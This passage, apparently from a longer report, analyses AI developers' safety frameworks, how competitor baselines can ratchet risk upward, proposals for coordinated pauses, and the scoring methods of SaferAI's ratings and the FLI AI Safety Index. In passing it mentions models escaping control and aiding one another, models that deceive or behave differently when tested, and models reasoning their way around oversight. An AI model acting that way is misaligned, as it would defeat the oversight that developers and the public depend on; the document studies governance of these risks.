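The argument is strongest for misuse. If anyone can already get help with a chemical weapon from one company's model, another company's refusal to help does little good. The argument is much weaker for loss of control, because a model that escapes from Anthropic is dangerous however careless OpenAI has been. Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1% chance of causing a loss-of-control event. A second such model would roughly double the chance (to 1.99%, if the two are independent), and several escaped models might also help one another. The developers' argument is therefore weakest where their pause commitments would matter most, since loss of control is the main reason to worry about superintelligence.

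The argument also takes the race as given, although a leading company affects how fast its competitors move. Amodei's "Race to the Top" is the idea that a successful and careful company leads its competitors to adopt better practices. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's strategy also induces others to race to superintelligence. Amodei partly concedes this, writing that being ahead accelerates the field.

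### How standards could ratchet down

A model's marginal risk is the risk it adds to what already exists. Measuring this is sensible, but the result depends on the baseline. A developer can compare its new model with what people could do without AI, with its own previous model, with the models available in some past year, or with a competitor's model today. Williams and colleagues found that, by October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organizations with safety frameworks referred to competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly. They doubt that an aviation company could persuade a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

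This baseline can rise with each decision. Suppose developers A, B and C together create a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe, and each considers an increase of up to a tenth of the current risk too small to matter. A relaxes a safeguard, which raises the total to 1.1%. B compares its plans with this new level and relaxes a safeguard too, raising the total to 1.21%. C does the same, and the total reaches 1.33%. After four such rounds, or twelve decisions, the yearly risk is about 3.1%, roughly triple the original, even though no developer made a change it considered meaningful.

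The moving baseline causes the harm. If all three had measured against the original 1%, A would have used up the entire allowance, and B and C would have had to keep their safeguards. Anthropic already uses something like a fixed baseline in one place, its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. That threshold depends on whether a model can replace experts whom a team would otherwise have to recruit, and Anthropic suggests judging "otherwise" by a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

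Standards can also fall all at once. Suppose A blocks 99 of every 100 dangerous requests, and a rival then releases a comparable model that blocks only 50. A could drop to 60 and still meet the requirement in OpenAI's clause to be more protective than the rival, but 40 in 100 dangerous requests to A would now succeed instead of one. Overall risk would stay about the same only if nearly all the people making those requests would otherwise have gone to the rival.

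Williams and colleagues doubt that bad actors would switch to a competitor's riskier model. Bad actors may not know about it, or may find it harder to use, especially if they have to run it themselves. They may also get more from two models with different strengths than from either alone. The harm from accidents, such as a chatbot encouraging a suicide, grows with the number of people exposed, so a competitor's carelessness does not excuse a developer's own.

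Developers would also have to measure their competitors' models and safeguards, though they have trouble measuring their own. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger protections without having determined whether the model needed them. A company judging a rival has to rely on public statements, which may be incomplete or exaggerated, and it has a commercial reason to conclude that the rival's safeguards are worse.

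Anthropic's current policy addresses some of this. If the company relies on marginal risk, it must get approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, publish its analysis of the competition, and explain what it did to encourage regulation. It also promises to say when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the added risk is small. These disclosures should help against a gradual ratchet, which depends on nobody noticing the total risk. They would help less against a sudden drop in safety standards, when everyone can see what is happening and each company still thinks it has to follow.

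Four developers have weakened their pause commitments within about two years. This fits the pattern Williams and colleagues feared, but it does not prove that the clauses on competitors were the cause, because all four companies were under similar commercial pressure and might have weakened their commitments anyway.

### Support for a coordinated pause

A joint pause could address the concern that if one developer paused, others would carry on. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced within days of each other that they endorsed the option of slowing or pausing the development of the most advanced AI, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. But the Future of Life Institute notes that this would require several well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop simultaneously on identical and verifiable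 terms. No company offered to go first, and none of the proposals defined what would trigger a pause, what would end it, or who would judge whether those conditions had been met.

In September, Amodei (2026) went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reported that leaders of other large AI companies had joined the call. OpenAI later proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. At each successive limit, developers would have to pass a check by showing that their safeguards are adequate. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, the proposal does not specify where the first limit would be or how a company would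 pass the check.

Meanwhile, both companies paused some work on their own. In August, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, and it was also dealing with a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kanchwala reported in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* that OpenAI had paused certain training of its most advanced models. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first Critical model and set out stronger safeguards for releasing it.

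Anthropic announced its own steps on 30 November. It has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security can keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It has also delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*). After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable.

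These steps weaken the claim that no company can hold back alone, at least when the delay lasts only a few weeks. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's trading proves little, but investors evidently didn't see the delay as a disaster.

The 14-day wait is the closest thing to an unconditional promise about automated research, and it is very short. Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days for a future law. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who wants development to stop altogether, harshly criticizes the difference in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models would come between the start of runaway self-improvement and the most dangerous capabilities. On that assumption, the 14-day waits would add at most 84 days in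 total, compared with 360 to 540 days under the proposed law. The real delay would probably be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during each wait.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagrees with Amodei about the order of events. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues for pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing its lead. He thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so he sees no way to get the risk very low without a deal. Amodei thinks the right choices can make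 the risk very small, and he wants to slow down without stopping.

Anthropic has not yet written the 14-day wait into its Responsible Scaling Policy. It calls the wait an experiment, and Amodei says he hopes to formalize the company's voluntary steps over time. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027.

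## How does SaferAI score safety frameworks against practice in other dangerous industries?

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, compares developers' safety frameworks with the way aviation, nuclear power and finance manage risk. Stelling and colleagues took those industries' practices from an earlier paper led by SaferAI's chief executive, Siméon Campos, and turned them into 65 criteria. They scored twelve companies' frameworks on each one. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34% overall.

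### How the scoring works

Each score is one of seven percentages.

| Score | What the framework contains on that criterion |
|---|---|
| 0% | No mention |
| 10% | A bare acknowledgement with almost no detail |
| 25% | Some early thinking, with sparse detail |
| 50% | A structured approach with important gaps |
| 75% | Substantial detail with minor gaps |
| 90% | Comprehensive detail, including unusual cases |
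| 100% | An exemplary treatment |

A firm promise scores higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something. Stelling and colleagues published more than 100,000 words explaining their scores, with quotations from the frameworks and suggested improvements, so a company that disagrees can see which sentence lowered its score.

The criteria fall into four dimensions, and each dimension counts for a quarter of the total.

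| Dimension | Parts and their weights within the dimension |
|---|---|
| Risk identification | Known risks 40%, unknown risks 20%, risk modelling (working out step by step how a danger could lead to harm) 40% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | Setting a risk tolerance 35%, turning it into thresholds 65% |
| Risk treatment | Safeguards 50%, monitoring 50% |
| Risk governance | Decision-making 25%, advice and challenge 20%, audit 20%, oversight 20%, culture 10%, transparency 5% |

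For example, OpenAI scored 16% for risk tolerance, the most risk a company is willing to accept. It got 50% for describing its tolerance in words, 10% for attaching probabilities to scenarios, and 0% for expressing the tolerance entirely in numbers. The average of these is 20%, which counts for four-fifths of the mark. The other fifth depends on how the company chose its tolerance, for which OpenAI got 0%. Risk tolerance makes up 8.75% of the total (35% of a quarter), so this mark adds 1.4 points to OpenAI's overall score.

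With this many criteria, no single promise affects the total much. A policy of halting development when safeguards fall short counts for 3.25% of the total. Anthropic got 50% for its policy, so scoring zero would have lowered its total by less than two percentage points. For readers who mainly want to know whether a company would stop, the score on that criterion is more useful than the total.

### From a risk tolerance to a control

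SaferAI asks companies to turn their risk tolerance into two kinds of measurement. A key risk indicator is a sign of how much risk there is, such as a model's score on a test of hacking skill. A key control indicator is a sign of how well a safeguard works, such as the share of harmful requests it blocks. The company sets thresholds for these in pairs, so that if the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach its own. If it can't, the company should pause development or deployment until it can.

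In an example with invented numbers, a company accepts less than a 1% chance per year that criminals will use its model to cause more than $500 million in damage. It studies how such an attack would unfold and estimates that, without safeguards, a model able to solve half of a set of expert hacking problems would raise the yearly chance to 20%. It then sets the threshold for its risk indicator at solving half of the problems.

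The company must now work out how effective its safeguards need to be. If the danger falls in proportion to the number of attempts that get through, blocking 95% of attempts would reduce the chance from 20% to exactly 1%. For a safety margin, the company requires its safeguards to block 98%, which would reduce the chance to 0.4%.

Its next model solves 55% of the problems, so the control is now required. Testers make 1,000 attempts to get help with an attack, and 50 succeed. The safeguards blocked only 95%, so the company postpones the release. Engineers add another filter, the testers try again, and this time 10 succeed. With 99% blocked, the estimated yearly chance is 0.2%, and the company can release the model. Afterwards it must keep testing, because attackers will find new tricks, and revise the 20% estimate if, for example, other hacking tools become cheaper.

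Blocking requests does nothing against a thief who copies the model's weights, so SaferAI also looks for containment thresholds, which concern security. For models that might act against their developer, it looks for thresholds on "assurance processes", which provide evidence that a model won't cause harm even if it is capable of it. Examples include searching a model's internal workings for signs of deception and measuring how often it misbehaves.

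The real frameworks have parts of this chain. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology acts as a risk indicator, and the safeguards it triggers are the control. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 75%, the highest score, for describing what its safeguards against misuse should achieve. OpenAI says they should resist attempts to trick the model, detect harmful use, and limit some access to vetted users. But OpenAI got only 10% for putting numbers on these aims, and no company did better. None of the twelve companies promises, for example, that fewer than 1% of attempts to get around its safeguards will succeed. The Future of Life Institute likewise found no clear link between OpenAI's thresholds and particular tests.

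Google DeepMind scored highest, at 50%, for explaining why its controls should be sufficient. It ties its capability thresholds to security levels defined by the research organization RAND and gives reasons for each pairing. No company shows that the remaining risk would be below a stated tolerance.

### What the scores were

| Company | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Overall |
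|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% | 16% |
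| Magic | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% | 8% |
| Median | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% | 18% |
| Peer ceiling | 75% | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% |

The peer ceiling is the score a company would get by copying, for each criterion, the best provision found at any of the twelve companies. It is 54%, three times the median. This is the study's most useful number because it helps rebut the objection that SaferAI is asking for the impossible. At least one company has already written down each provision that counts towards it.

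The ceiling is highest in governance, at 75%, but the median there is only 20%. Companies could adopt the risk committees, risk officers and auditors that banks or airlines use, and a few have taken such steps. Anthropic has an executive in charge of its policy, G42 has a management risk committee, and NVIDIA promises regular safety drills. In risk analysis the ceiling is only 39%, so even a company that copied every other company's practices would score poorly. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the gap in governance exists mainly because companies haven't adopted known practices, while in risk analysis the methods may not exist yet.

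For 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score belongs to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues count as leading in model capabilities (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI). Companies outside the five may have good ideas, or they may make ambitious promises more easily because they face less pressure to carry them out. SaferAI also has a disclosed conflict of interest, since it helped G42 write its framework and G42 came third. This matters more for G42's rank than for the ceiling, because G42 alone has the top score on only three criteria, and without those scores the ceiling would fall by about 1.5 points.

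### Loss of control, unknown risks and risk tolerance

The safeguards are weakest against loss of control. The median score for assurance processes is 6%, and the highest is OpenAI's 30%. Anthropic commits to developing an affirmative case that its models are safe but gives no plan for doing so. Google DeepMind says it is researching ways to handle models that could reason their way around oversight, but it doesn't name them or say when they might be ready. OpenAI lists properties a safe model should have, such as being unable to carry out tasks autonomously, but the list doesn't explain how to achieve them.

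This may be a fair picture of the science, since nobody knows how to guarantee that a very capable model will behave safely. But it is easy to miss in the overall scores, because the criteria that deal specifically with assurance processes and their thresholds make up only about 5% of the total. G42 came third despite scoring 2% for its assurance processes and zero for thresholds on them. A high overall score in this study is therefore weak evidence that a company is ready for superintelligence.

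The results on unknown risks are even worse. Nine companies got 0% for looking for new kinds of danger before release, and none got more than 10%. OpenAI's first framework had a dedicated workstream for finding and adding new categories of risk. The current one doesn't, though it mentions adversarial testing and bug bounties, which the Future of Life Institute listed under the identification of unknown risks. SaferAI's 0% score still seems defensible, because finding a new weakness in a known defence is different from discovering a kind of harm that nobody had considered.

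Meta scored highest at looking for new risks after release, with 63%. Its framework describes workshops with experts and a way to add new areas of risk. But the process starts only when a model can help someone carry out a threat scenario from beginning to end, so it could miss a model that helps with most of the steps.

Meta scored highest on risk tolerance, with 22%, largely because it names the outcomes it wants to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from automated fraud. Google DeepMind explicitly declined to set criteria for how much misalignment risk it would accept, saying its thresholds in that area were exploratory. No company explained how it chose its tolerance, and almost none mentioned asking regulators or the public. A company that adopted the best practices of all its peers would still score only 23%.

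Every company also scored zero on one promise that would cost little to write: letting outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

### How the ratings have changed

SaferAI's first ratings, from October 2024, aren't comparable with the current ones because they were out of 5 and drew on all of a company's public documents, including research papers. Chow (2024) reported in TIME that xAI came last. According to SaferAI's post *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, no company scored above 4, the mark for strong risk management. SaferAI later switched to percentages and rated only the frameworks, partly because companies that publish a lot would otherwise have had an advantage. When the July 2025 ratings came out, Campos told Semafor that writing the plans down at all had been "a big step" for many companies.

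The scores above come from the 2026 revision of the study. Overall scores had changed little since July 2025. Anthropic went from 35% to 34%, Meta from 22% to 21% and xAI from 18% to 16%, while OpenAI stayed at 33% and Google DeepMind at 20%. The component scores changed much more. The Future of Life Institute (2025) published the July 2025 scores for risk identification, which are compared with the newer scores below.

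| Company | Risk identification, July 2025 | Risk identification, 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 28% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 27% | 32% |
| Google DeepMind | 17% | 22% |
| Meta | 33% | 23% |
| xAI | 5% | 22% |

Some of these changes follow from new documents. xAI's August 2025 framework did better on identification but lost marks elsewhere because it replaced "would" with "may" in many places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind lost marks because its new threshold for automated research referred only to historical rates, while the old one gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example.

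OpenAI's framework, however, had not changed since April 2025. Its score for covering known risks still rose from 50% to 75%, and its score for explaining which risks it leaves out rose from 10% to 50%. Stelling and colleagues say they kept their method fixed and rechecked other companies' scores whenever one company updated its framework, so they most likely read the same text differently the second time. They acknowledge that scoring involves judgement and that reasonable people might disagree. Still, a 40-point increase on one criterion is large, and a good reason not to give much weight to small differences between companies.

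SaferAI last updated its online ranking in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. The study's scoring closed before February 2026, and three of the five leading developers have since replaced the documents it covers. Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, which should lower its score for halting development. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) introduced a broader framework that now covers loss of control. Meta should gain marks for identifying risks but lose some for no longer listing "Stop" as a response. Google DeepMind had lost marks for mostly using a single level of threshold. The April 2026 version of its framework adds a lower level for significant but not severe harm.

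### Promises without conduct or quality

The study scores what companies have written, and their conduct can be worse or better than the text suggests. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. In July xAI released Grok 4, whose results on cybersecurity tests exceeded them, and in August it published a final framework without those thresholds. A score based only on the final text would reflect the missing thresholds but not the fact that a model had already exceeded them. Anthropic described open-ended testing for unknown risks in a 2022 research paper, but SaferAI gave it no credit because the practice isn't in its framework and may have been a one-off experiment.

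Stelling and colleagues reply that they chose practices which companies ought to document publicly. They think the legal liability that detailed promises may create is part of what makes a company accountable. This is a good answer for matters such as who can stop a release. It seems to hold for security too, even though details could help an attacker, because Amazon described its security measures in nearly three pages and got the highest score for them.

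A harder problem is that the scoring rewards a company for leaving a commitment in its framework that it no longer intends to honour. GovAI's commentary on Anthropic's new policy argues that a company should be honest about its constraints rather than retain commitments it won't follow. Holden Karnofsky, who defends the new policy in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), has also argued that rigid commitments can distort how risk is assessed. That seems plausible, because if crossing a threshold forces a company to stop, its staff have a strong reason to conclude that the model hasn't crossed it. Stelling and colleagues accept that flexibility may suit a framework meant for a company's own learning. But an outsider can't hold a company to the word "may", and the researchers conclude that current frameworks work better for internal learning than for accountability.

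The criteria also mostly measure whether a process exists rather than how good it is. In the hacking example, the company could have set its threshold at 95% of the problems instead of half. A dangerous model would then pass without triggering any control, and the company could still get full marks for having a clear threshold. SaferAI also asks companies to justify their pairs of thresholds, which should catch some of these cases, but that criterion counts for only 3.25% of the total. A company can also get credit for hiring an outside auditor who lacks expertise or independence. Anthropic scored 75% for external audits that covered whether it had followed its procedures, but not whether the procedures worked.

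The researchers set the weights by their own judgement of what matters, and those weights determine which company ranks first. Anthropic leads OpenAI by one point because of its higher governance score. If governance were excluded, OpenAI would lead by about 33% to 29%.

### Is nuclear power a fair comparison?

A nuclear engineer can estimate how often a valve fails by testing many valves and studying decades of records. Nobody has such records for AI catastrophes, so the 20% in the hacking example would be little better than a guess in real life, and every number after it depends on it. AI models, unlike valves, also sometimes behave differently when someone is testing them.

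*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a lack of scientific consensus and a poor fit between AI developers' practices and established risk management. Two of its co-authors, Henry Papadatos and Malcolm Murray, also worked on SaferAI's study, so SaferAI's researchers are aware of the problem.

Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational and say low scores may be natural in such a young field. They use it anyway because regulators, investors and the public may expect the same assurance from AI companies as from other dangerous industries. They also argue that AI needs more preparation than those industries did. Aviation became safer partly by learning from crashes, but a company might not get a second chance after losing control of a model, and AI abilities may improve faster than safeguards.

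The argument for preparing in advance is persuasive, but the failure rates are still missing. A company can choose a risk tolerance without accident data, because how much risk it is willing to impose on other people is a question of values. SaferAI gives partial credit for a tolerance described only in words. Proving that a model stays within a numerical tolerance is much harder, and a company that claimed to have done so today would probably deserve more suspicion than one that admitted it couldn't.

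The comparison is fairest for governance, because a company can appoint a risk officer, give auditors access or let its board overrule the chief executive without knowing the probability of a disaster. Google DeepMind scored 12% on governance, Meta 15% and xAI 16%, all below the median. These low scores can't be excused much by how new the science is.

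## How does the AI Safety Index turn evidence into a grade?

The AI Safety Index depends much more on judgement than SaferAI's scores do. SaferAI combines its 65 criteria with fixed weights, so a reader can trace each score back to the text of a framework. For the Index, staff at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, collect the evidence, and a panel of outside experts turns it into letter grades. The Index is meant to appear twice a year, but in early December 2026 the institute's website still listed the Summer 2026 edition, from July, as the latest.

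### Nine developers and 37 indicators

The Institute chose which companies to assess by starting with the 11 April 2026 rankings on Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models. It also considered whether each company was still investing in the most capable models, and it wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. The regional rule probably helped Mistral, which joined the Index in this edition. DeepSeek had no model in Arena's top ten on that date, but the Institute kept it for one more edition because of its sustained investment in research. It had made the same exception for Meta six months earlier.

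The indicators fall into six domains.

| Domain | Indicators | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing, rewards for people who find flaws |
| Current harms | 9 | Results on four safety benchmarks, watermarks, privacy, safeguards against tampering, serious incidents, military use |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | SaferAI's four dimensions, from risk identification to governance |
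| Existential safety | 4 | Strategy, monitoring of models used internally, safety research, support for outside researchers |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure, and three indicators on whistleblowing |
| Information sharing | 10 | Published instructions to models, voluntary commitments, incident reporting, leaders' statements on extreme risk, lobbying |

Two indicators are new, the ones on serious incidents and military use. The other 35 come from the previous edition.

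Some of the domain names are a little misleading. Most of the governance domain concerns whistleblowing, so the question of who can stop a release comes up mainly under safety frameworks. Two of the ten indicators for information sharing concern a company's dealings with the Institute itself. Companies get credit for answering the Institute's survey and for endorsing its October 2025 statement on superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing it until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable. The survey indicator makes sense in this domain, but a company could share everything it knows and still oppose a ban. If a reviewer weighted all ten indicators equally, these two would make up a thirtieth of the overall grade.

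### From a grading sheet to a letter

The evidence runs up to 3 June 2026. Most of it is public: company documents, research papers, benchmark results and news reports. The Institute also sent the companies a survey on 20 April, with 16 questions on whistleblowing and the rest on outside testing, internal deployment and safety teams. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, although xAI had taken part in every earlier edition.

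The Institute's staff arrange the evidence in grading sheets, with a column for each company. On tests for biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic's column includes an exercise in which nine biology experts and two chemistry experts probed Claude Opus 4.7, along with several sets of laboratory tasks. xAI's column has mostly benchmark results for Grok 4.1 and comparisons with other models. DeepSeek's entry for V4 is "Not Mentioned".

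A reviewer reads the sheets for all six risk assessment indicators and gives each company a single letter grade for the domain. The sheets include grading scales with absolute standards, so in principle every company could get an A. They also describe what laws in the United States, Europe and China require, but only as background. In this domain, Anthropic received a C+, xAI a D- and DeepSeek an F.

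The reviewers' comments suggest two reasons why Anthropic received no more than a C+ despite its long column. They objected that no company had tested the model under review in a human uplift trial, an experiment on how much a model helps people do harm. They also found that almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety tests. Google DeepMind's column includes preliminary results from an outside laboratory's uplift trial, but these appear to come from its report on an earlier model.

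Four of the seven reviewers are machine learning professors: Stuart Russell at Berkeley, David Krueger at the University of Montreal, Tegan Maharaj at HEC Montréal and Sharon Li at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Robert Trager directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Yi Zeng is the founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Sneha Revanur founded Encode, a youth organization that campaigns for AI regulation. All seven volunteer their time. The Future of Life Institute says it wants the results to put reputational pressure on companies.

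Reviewers grade only the domains they know well. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), at least four reviewers graded each domain in the first edition. In Winter 2025 the minimum was three. The Institute's description of the 2026 method gives no minimum.

The Institute converts the reviewers' letter grades to numbers on the scale that American universities use: 4.0 for an A, 3.0 for a B, 2.0 for a C, 1.0 for a D and 0 for an F. A plus adds 0.3 and a minus subtracts 0.3. The average of the reviewers' grades is the domain score, and the unweighted average of the six domain scores is the overall score. The Institute then converts each score back into a letter grade, rounding down. For example, if three reviewers gave a company B-, B- and C+, the average would be 2.57 and the company would get a C+, because a B- requires 2.7.

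### The Summer 2026 scorecard

| Developer | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
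| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Two companies can get the same letter with different scores, because an F covers every score from 0 up to almost 0.7 and the other letters cover ranges of 0.3 or 0.4. Z.ai ranks higher than Alibaba, for example, even though their grades are identical except in governance, where Alibaba did better. Z.ai must have scored higher within the same letter in at least one other area.

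The Future of Life Institute published the 2026 domain grades only as letters, so readers can't tell where in a letter's range each grade falls. The previous edition gave the grades as numbers to two decimal places. The Institute could restore the decimals without extra work and without revealing any individual reviewer's grades.

### Working out Anthropic's grade

Anthropic's six letter grades correspond to 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3. These average 2.55, but its published score is 2.66.

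The difference arises because the Future of Life Institute averages the domain scores before converting them to letters. The conversion always rounds down, so averaging the letters gives too low a result. The Winter 2025 figures confirm this. Anthropic's domain scores were 3.18, 2.43, 2.65, 1.22, 2.82 and 3.74, which average 2.67, the overall score the Institute published. The 3.18 appeared as a B, although it is closer to a B+.

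Anthropic would have kept its overall C+ even if it had no plan at all for superintelligence and the panel had given it an F, worth zero, for existential safety. Its six letter grades would then average 14.0 ÷ 6, or 2.33, which is still a C+. Starting from the published score of 2.66 gives the same result. The D+ it received for existential safety stands for a score of at least 1.3 and less than 1.7, so replacing it with zero would lower the overall score by between 0.22 and 0.28, to about 2.4.

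The existential safety grade has a limited effect on a company's overall score. If Anthropic had received an A in that domain, its overall score would have risen to between 3.0 and 3.1, a B. A company with straight As in the other five domains and an F for existential safety would average 3.33, a B+.

Because the six domains are weighted equally, good whistleblowing rules and published model instructions can make up for the lack of a way to control superintelligence. This seems wrong for anyone who thinks loss of control could kill everyone, since a whistleblowing policy would be of no use if that happened. If existential safety counted for half of the total, Anthropic would get a C.

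Equal weights are defensible because any other set would also be a matter of opinion, and readers who disagree can reweight the domain grades themselves. Someone mainly worried about fraud or privacy would not want half the grade to depend on superintelligence. But most people probably see only the overall grade, which eWeek put in its headline.

### Four editions

| Developer | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
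|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F (0.65) | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D (1.11) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| xAI | D- (0.75) | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | – | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
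| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F (0.33) |
| *Indicators* | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| *Reviewers* | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

The Institute's website lists the first edition under November 2024, but the full report has the date 11 December.

Anthropic has come first every time, and its score rose by half a point between the first and second editions. Much of that rise may be due to changes in the indicators rather than in the company's practices. Its grades for risk assessment and current harms didn't change, while its grade for governance rose from C+ to A- and its grade for transparency, renamed information sharing, rose from D+ to A-. These were two of the domains in which the Institute had replaced many of the indicators. For example, the first edition had indicators on boards of directors, mission statements and testimony to lawmakers, and the second had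 indicators on published model instructions and the quality of whistleblowing policies.

The last two editions are easier to compare because they share 35 indicators and six reviewers. Of the eight companies in both editions, seven scored lower in July 2026 than in December 2025, and only Meta improved. Some of the declines were tiny, such as the 0.03-point drop that moved OpenAI from a C+ to a C. If one of four reviewers grading a domain had given OpenAI a B- instead of a C, it would have kept its C+. Two reviewers left the panel between these editions and one joined, which could easily have had as large an effect. The scores of xAI and DeepSeek each fell by more than half a point, which is much harder to explain by chance.

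A stable overall score can also hide larger changes in individual grades. Anthropic's total fell by only 0.01, but its grade for risk assessment dropped from B to C+ while four of its other grades rose. Its grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B- even though reviewers condemned the company in the same edition for weakening its promise to pause. The underlying score may have risen only from 2.65 to 2.70, and the reviewers also considered Anthropic's framework the most detailed of the five that companies had published. The panel was free to give that detail more weight than the weakened promise, so the higher grade does not mean that Anthropic has become more likely to pause.

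### Errors in the report

The Summer 2026 report contradicts itself in several places. Its key findings say that no company exceeds C- on existential safety, but the best grade for existential safety in the scorecard is D+. The statement is literally true, but it suggests that some company got a C-. The two-page summary and the website repeat the claim.

OpenAI has a C in the scorecard and a C+ in the text of the results, both with a score of 2.28. The C is correct under the Institute's rule, because a C+ starts at 2.3. The C+ may be left over from the previous edition, in which OpenAI scored 2.31.

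The rest are miscounts. The report mentions "eight companies" but names nine, and it describes a survey of 35 questions whose headings add up to 34. An older miscount is in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index* (2025), the two-page summary of the second edition, which gives 34 indicators, while the edition's web page lists 33.

None of these errors changes a score, but they suggest that nobody checked the text against the tables very carefully. The scorecard is therefore the better source for quoting grades.

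### Objections to the method

Companies decide what outsiders get to see, so a low grade may reflect bad practice or just a lack of disclosure. The Institute concedes that it often can't tell which. It says it chose indicators on which the public evidence shows real differences between companies, and it uses the survey to fill some of the gaps. Answering the survey helps companies. In Winter 2025, Google DeepMind had not published its whistleblowing policy, but it got the best assessment of governance quality because it had described the policy in detail in its answers.

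But choosing indicators by what outsiders can see leaves out some of the most important things. Companies rarely disclose how much they spend on protecting their model weights from theft, so the Institute can't assess it. It looks instead at how companies assess the cybersecurity risks of their models, but a company might test its model's hacking skills thoroughly and still protect the weights poorly.

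Reviewers also disagree about how to interpret missing evidence. On governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found little to evaluate, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there. All three got an F. The grade seems fair if the aim is to reward accountability that outsiders can see, but it isn't evidence that these companies treat whistleblowers badly.

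The Institute also can't check most of what companies disclose. It assumes that official reports are truthful and calls this a significant limitation given the stakes. False claims would presumably raise grades far more often than lower them, so the best grades deserve the most suspicion. News reports provide a partial check. For example, Meta's whistleblowing policy looked reasonable on paper, but reviewers marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. The 2026 survey asked companies for the first time about their financial and governance ties to outside evaluators, though it relies on their own answers.

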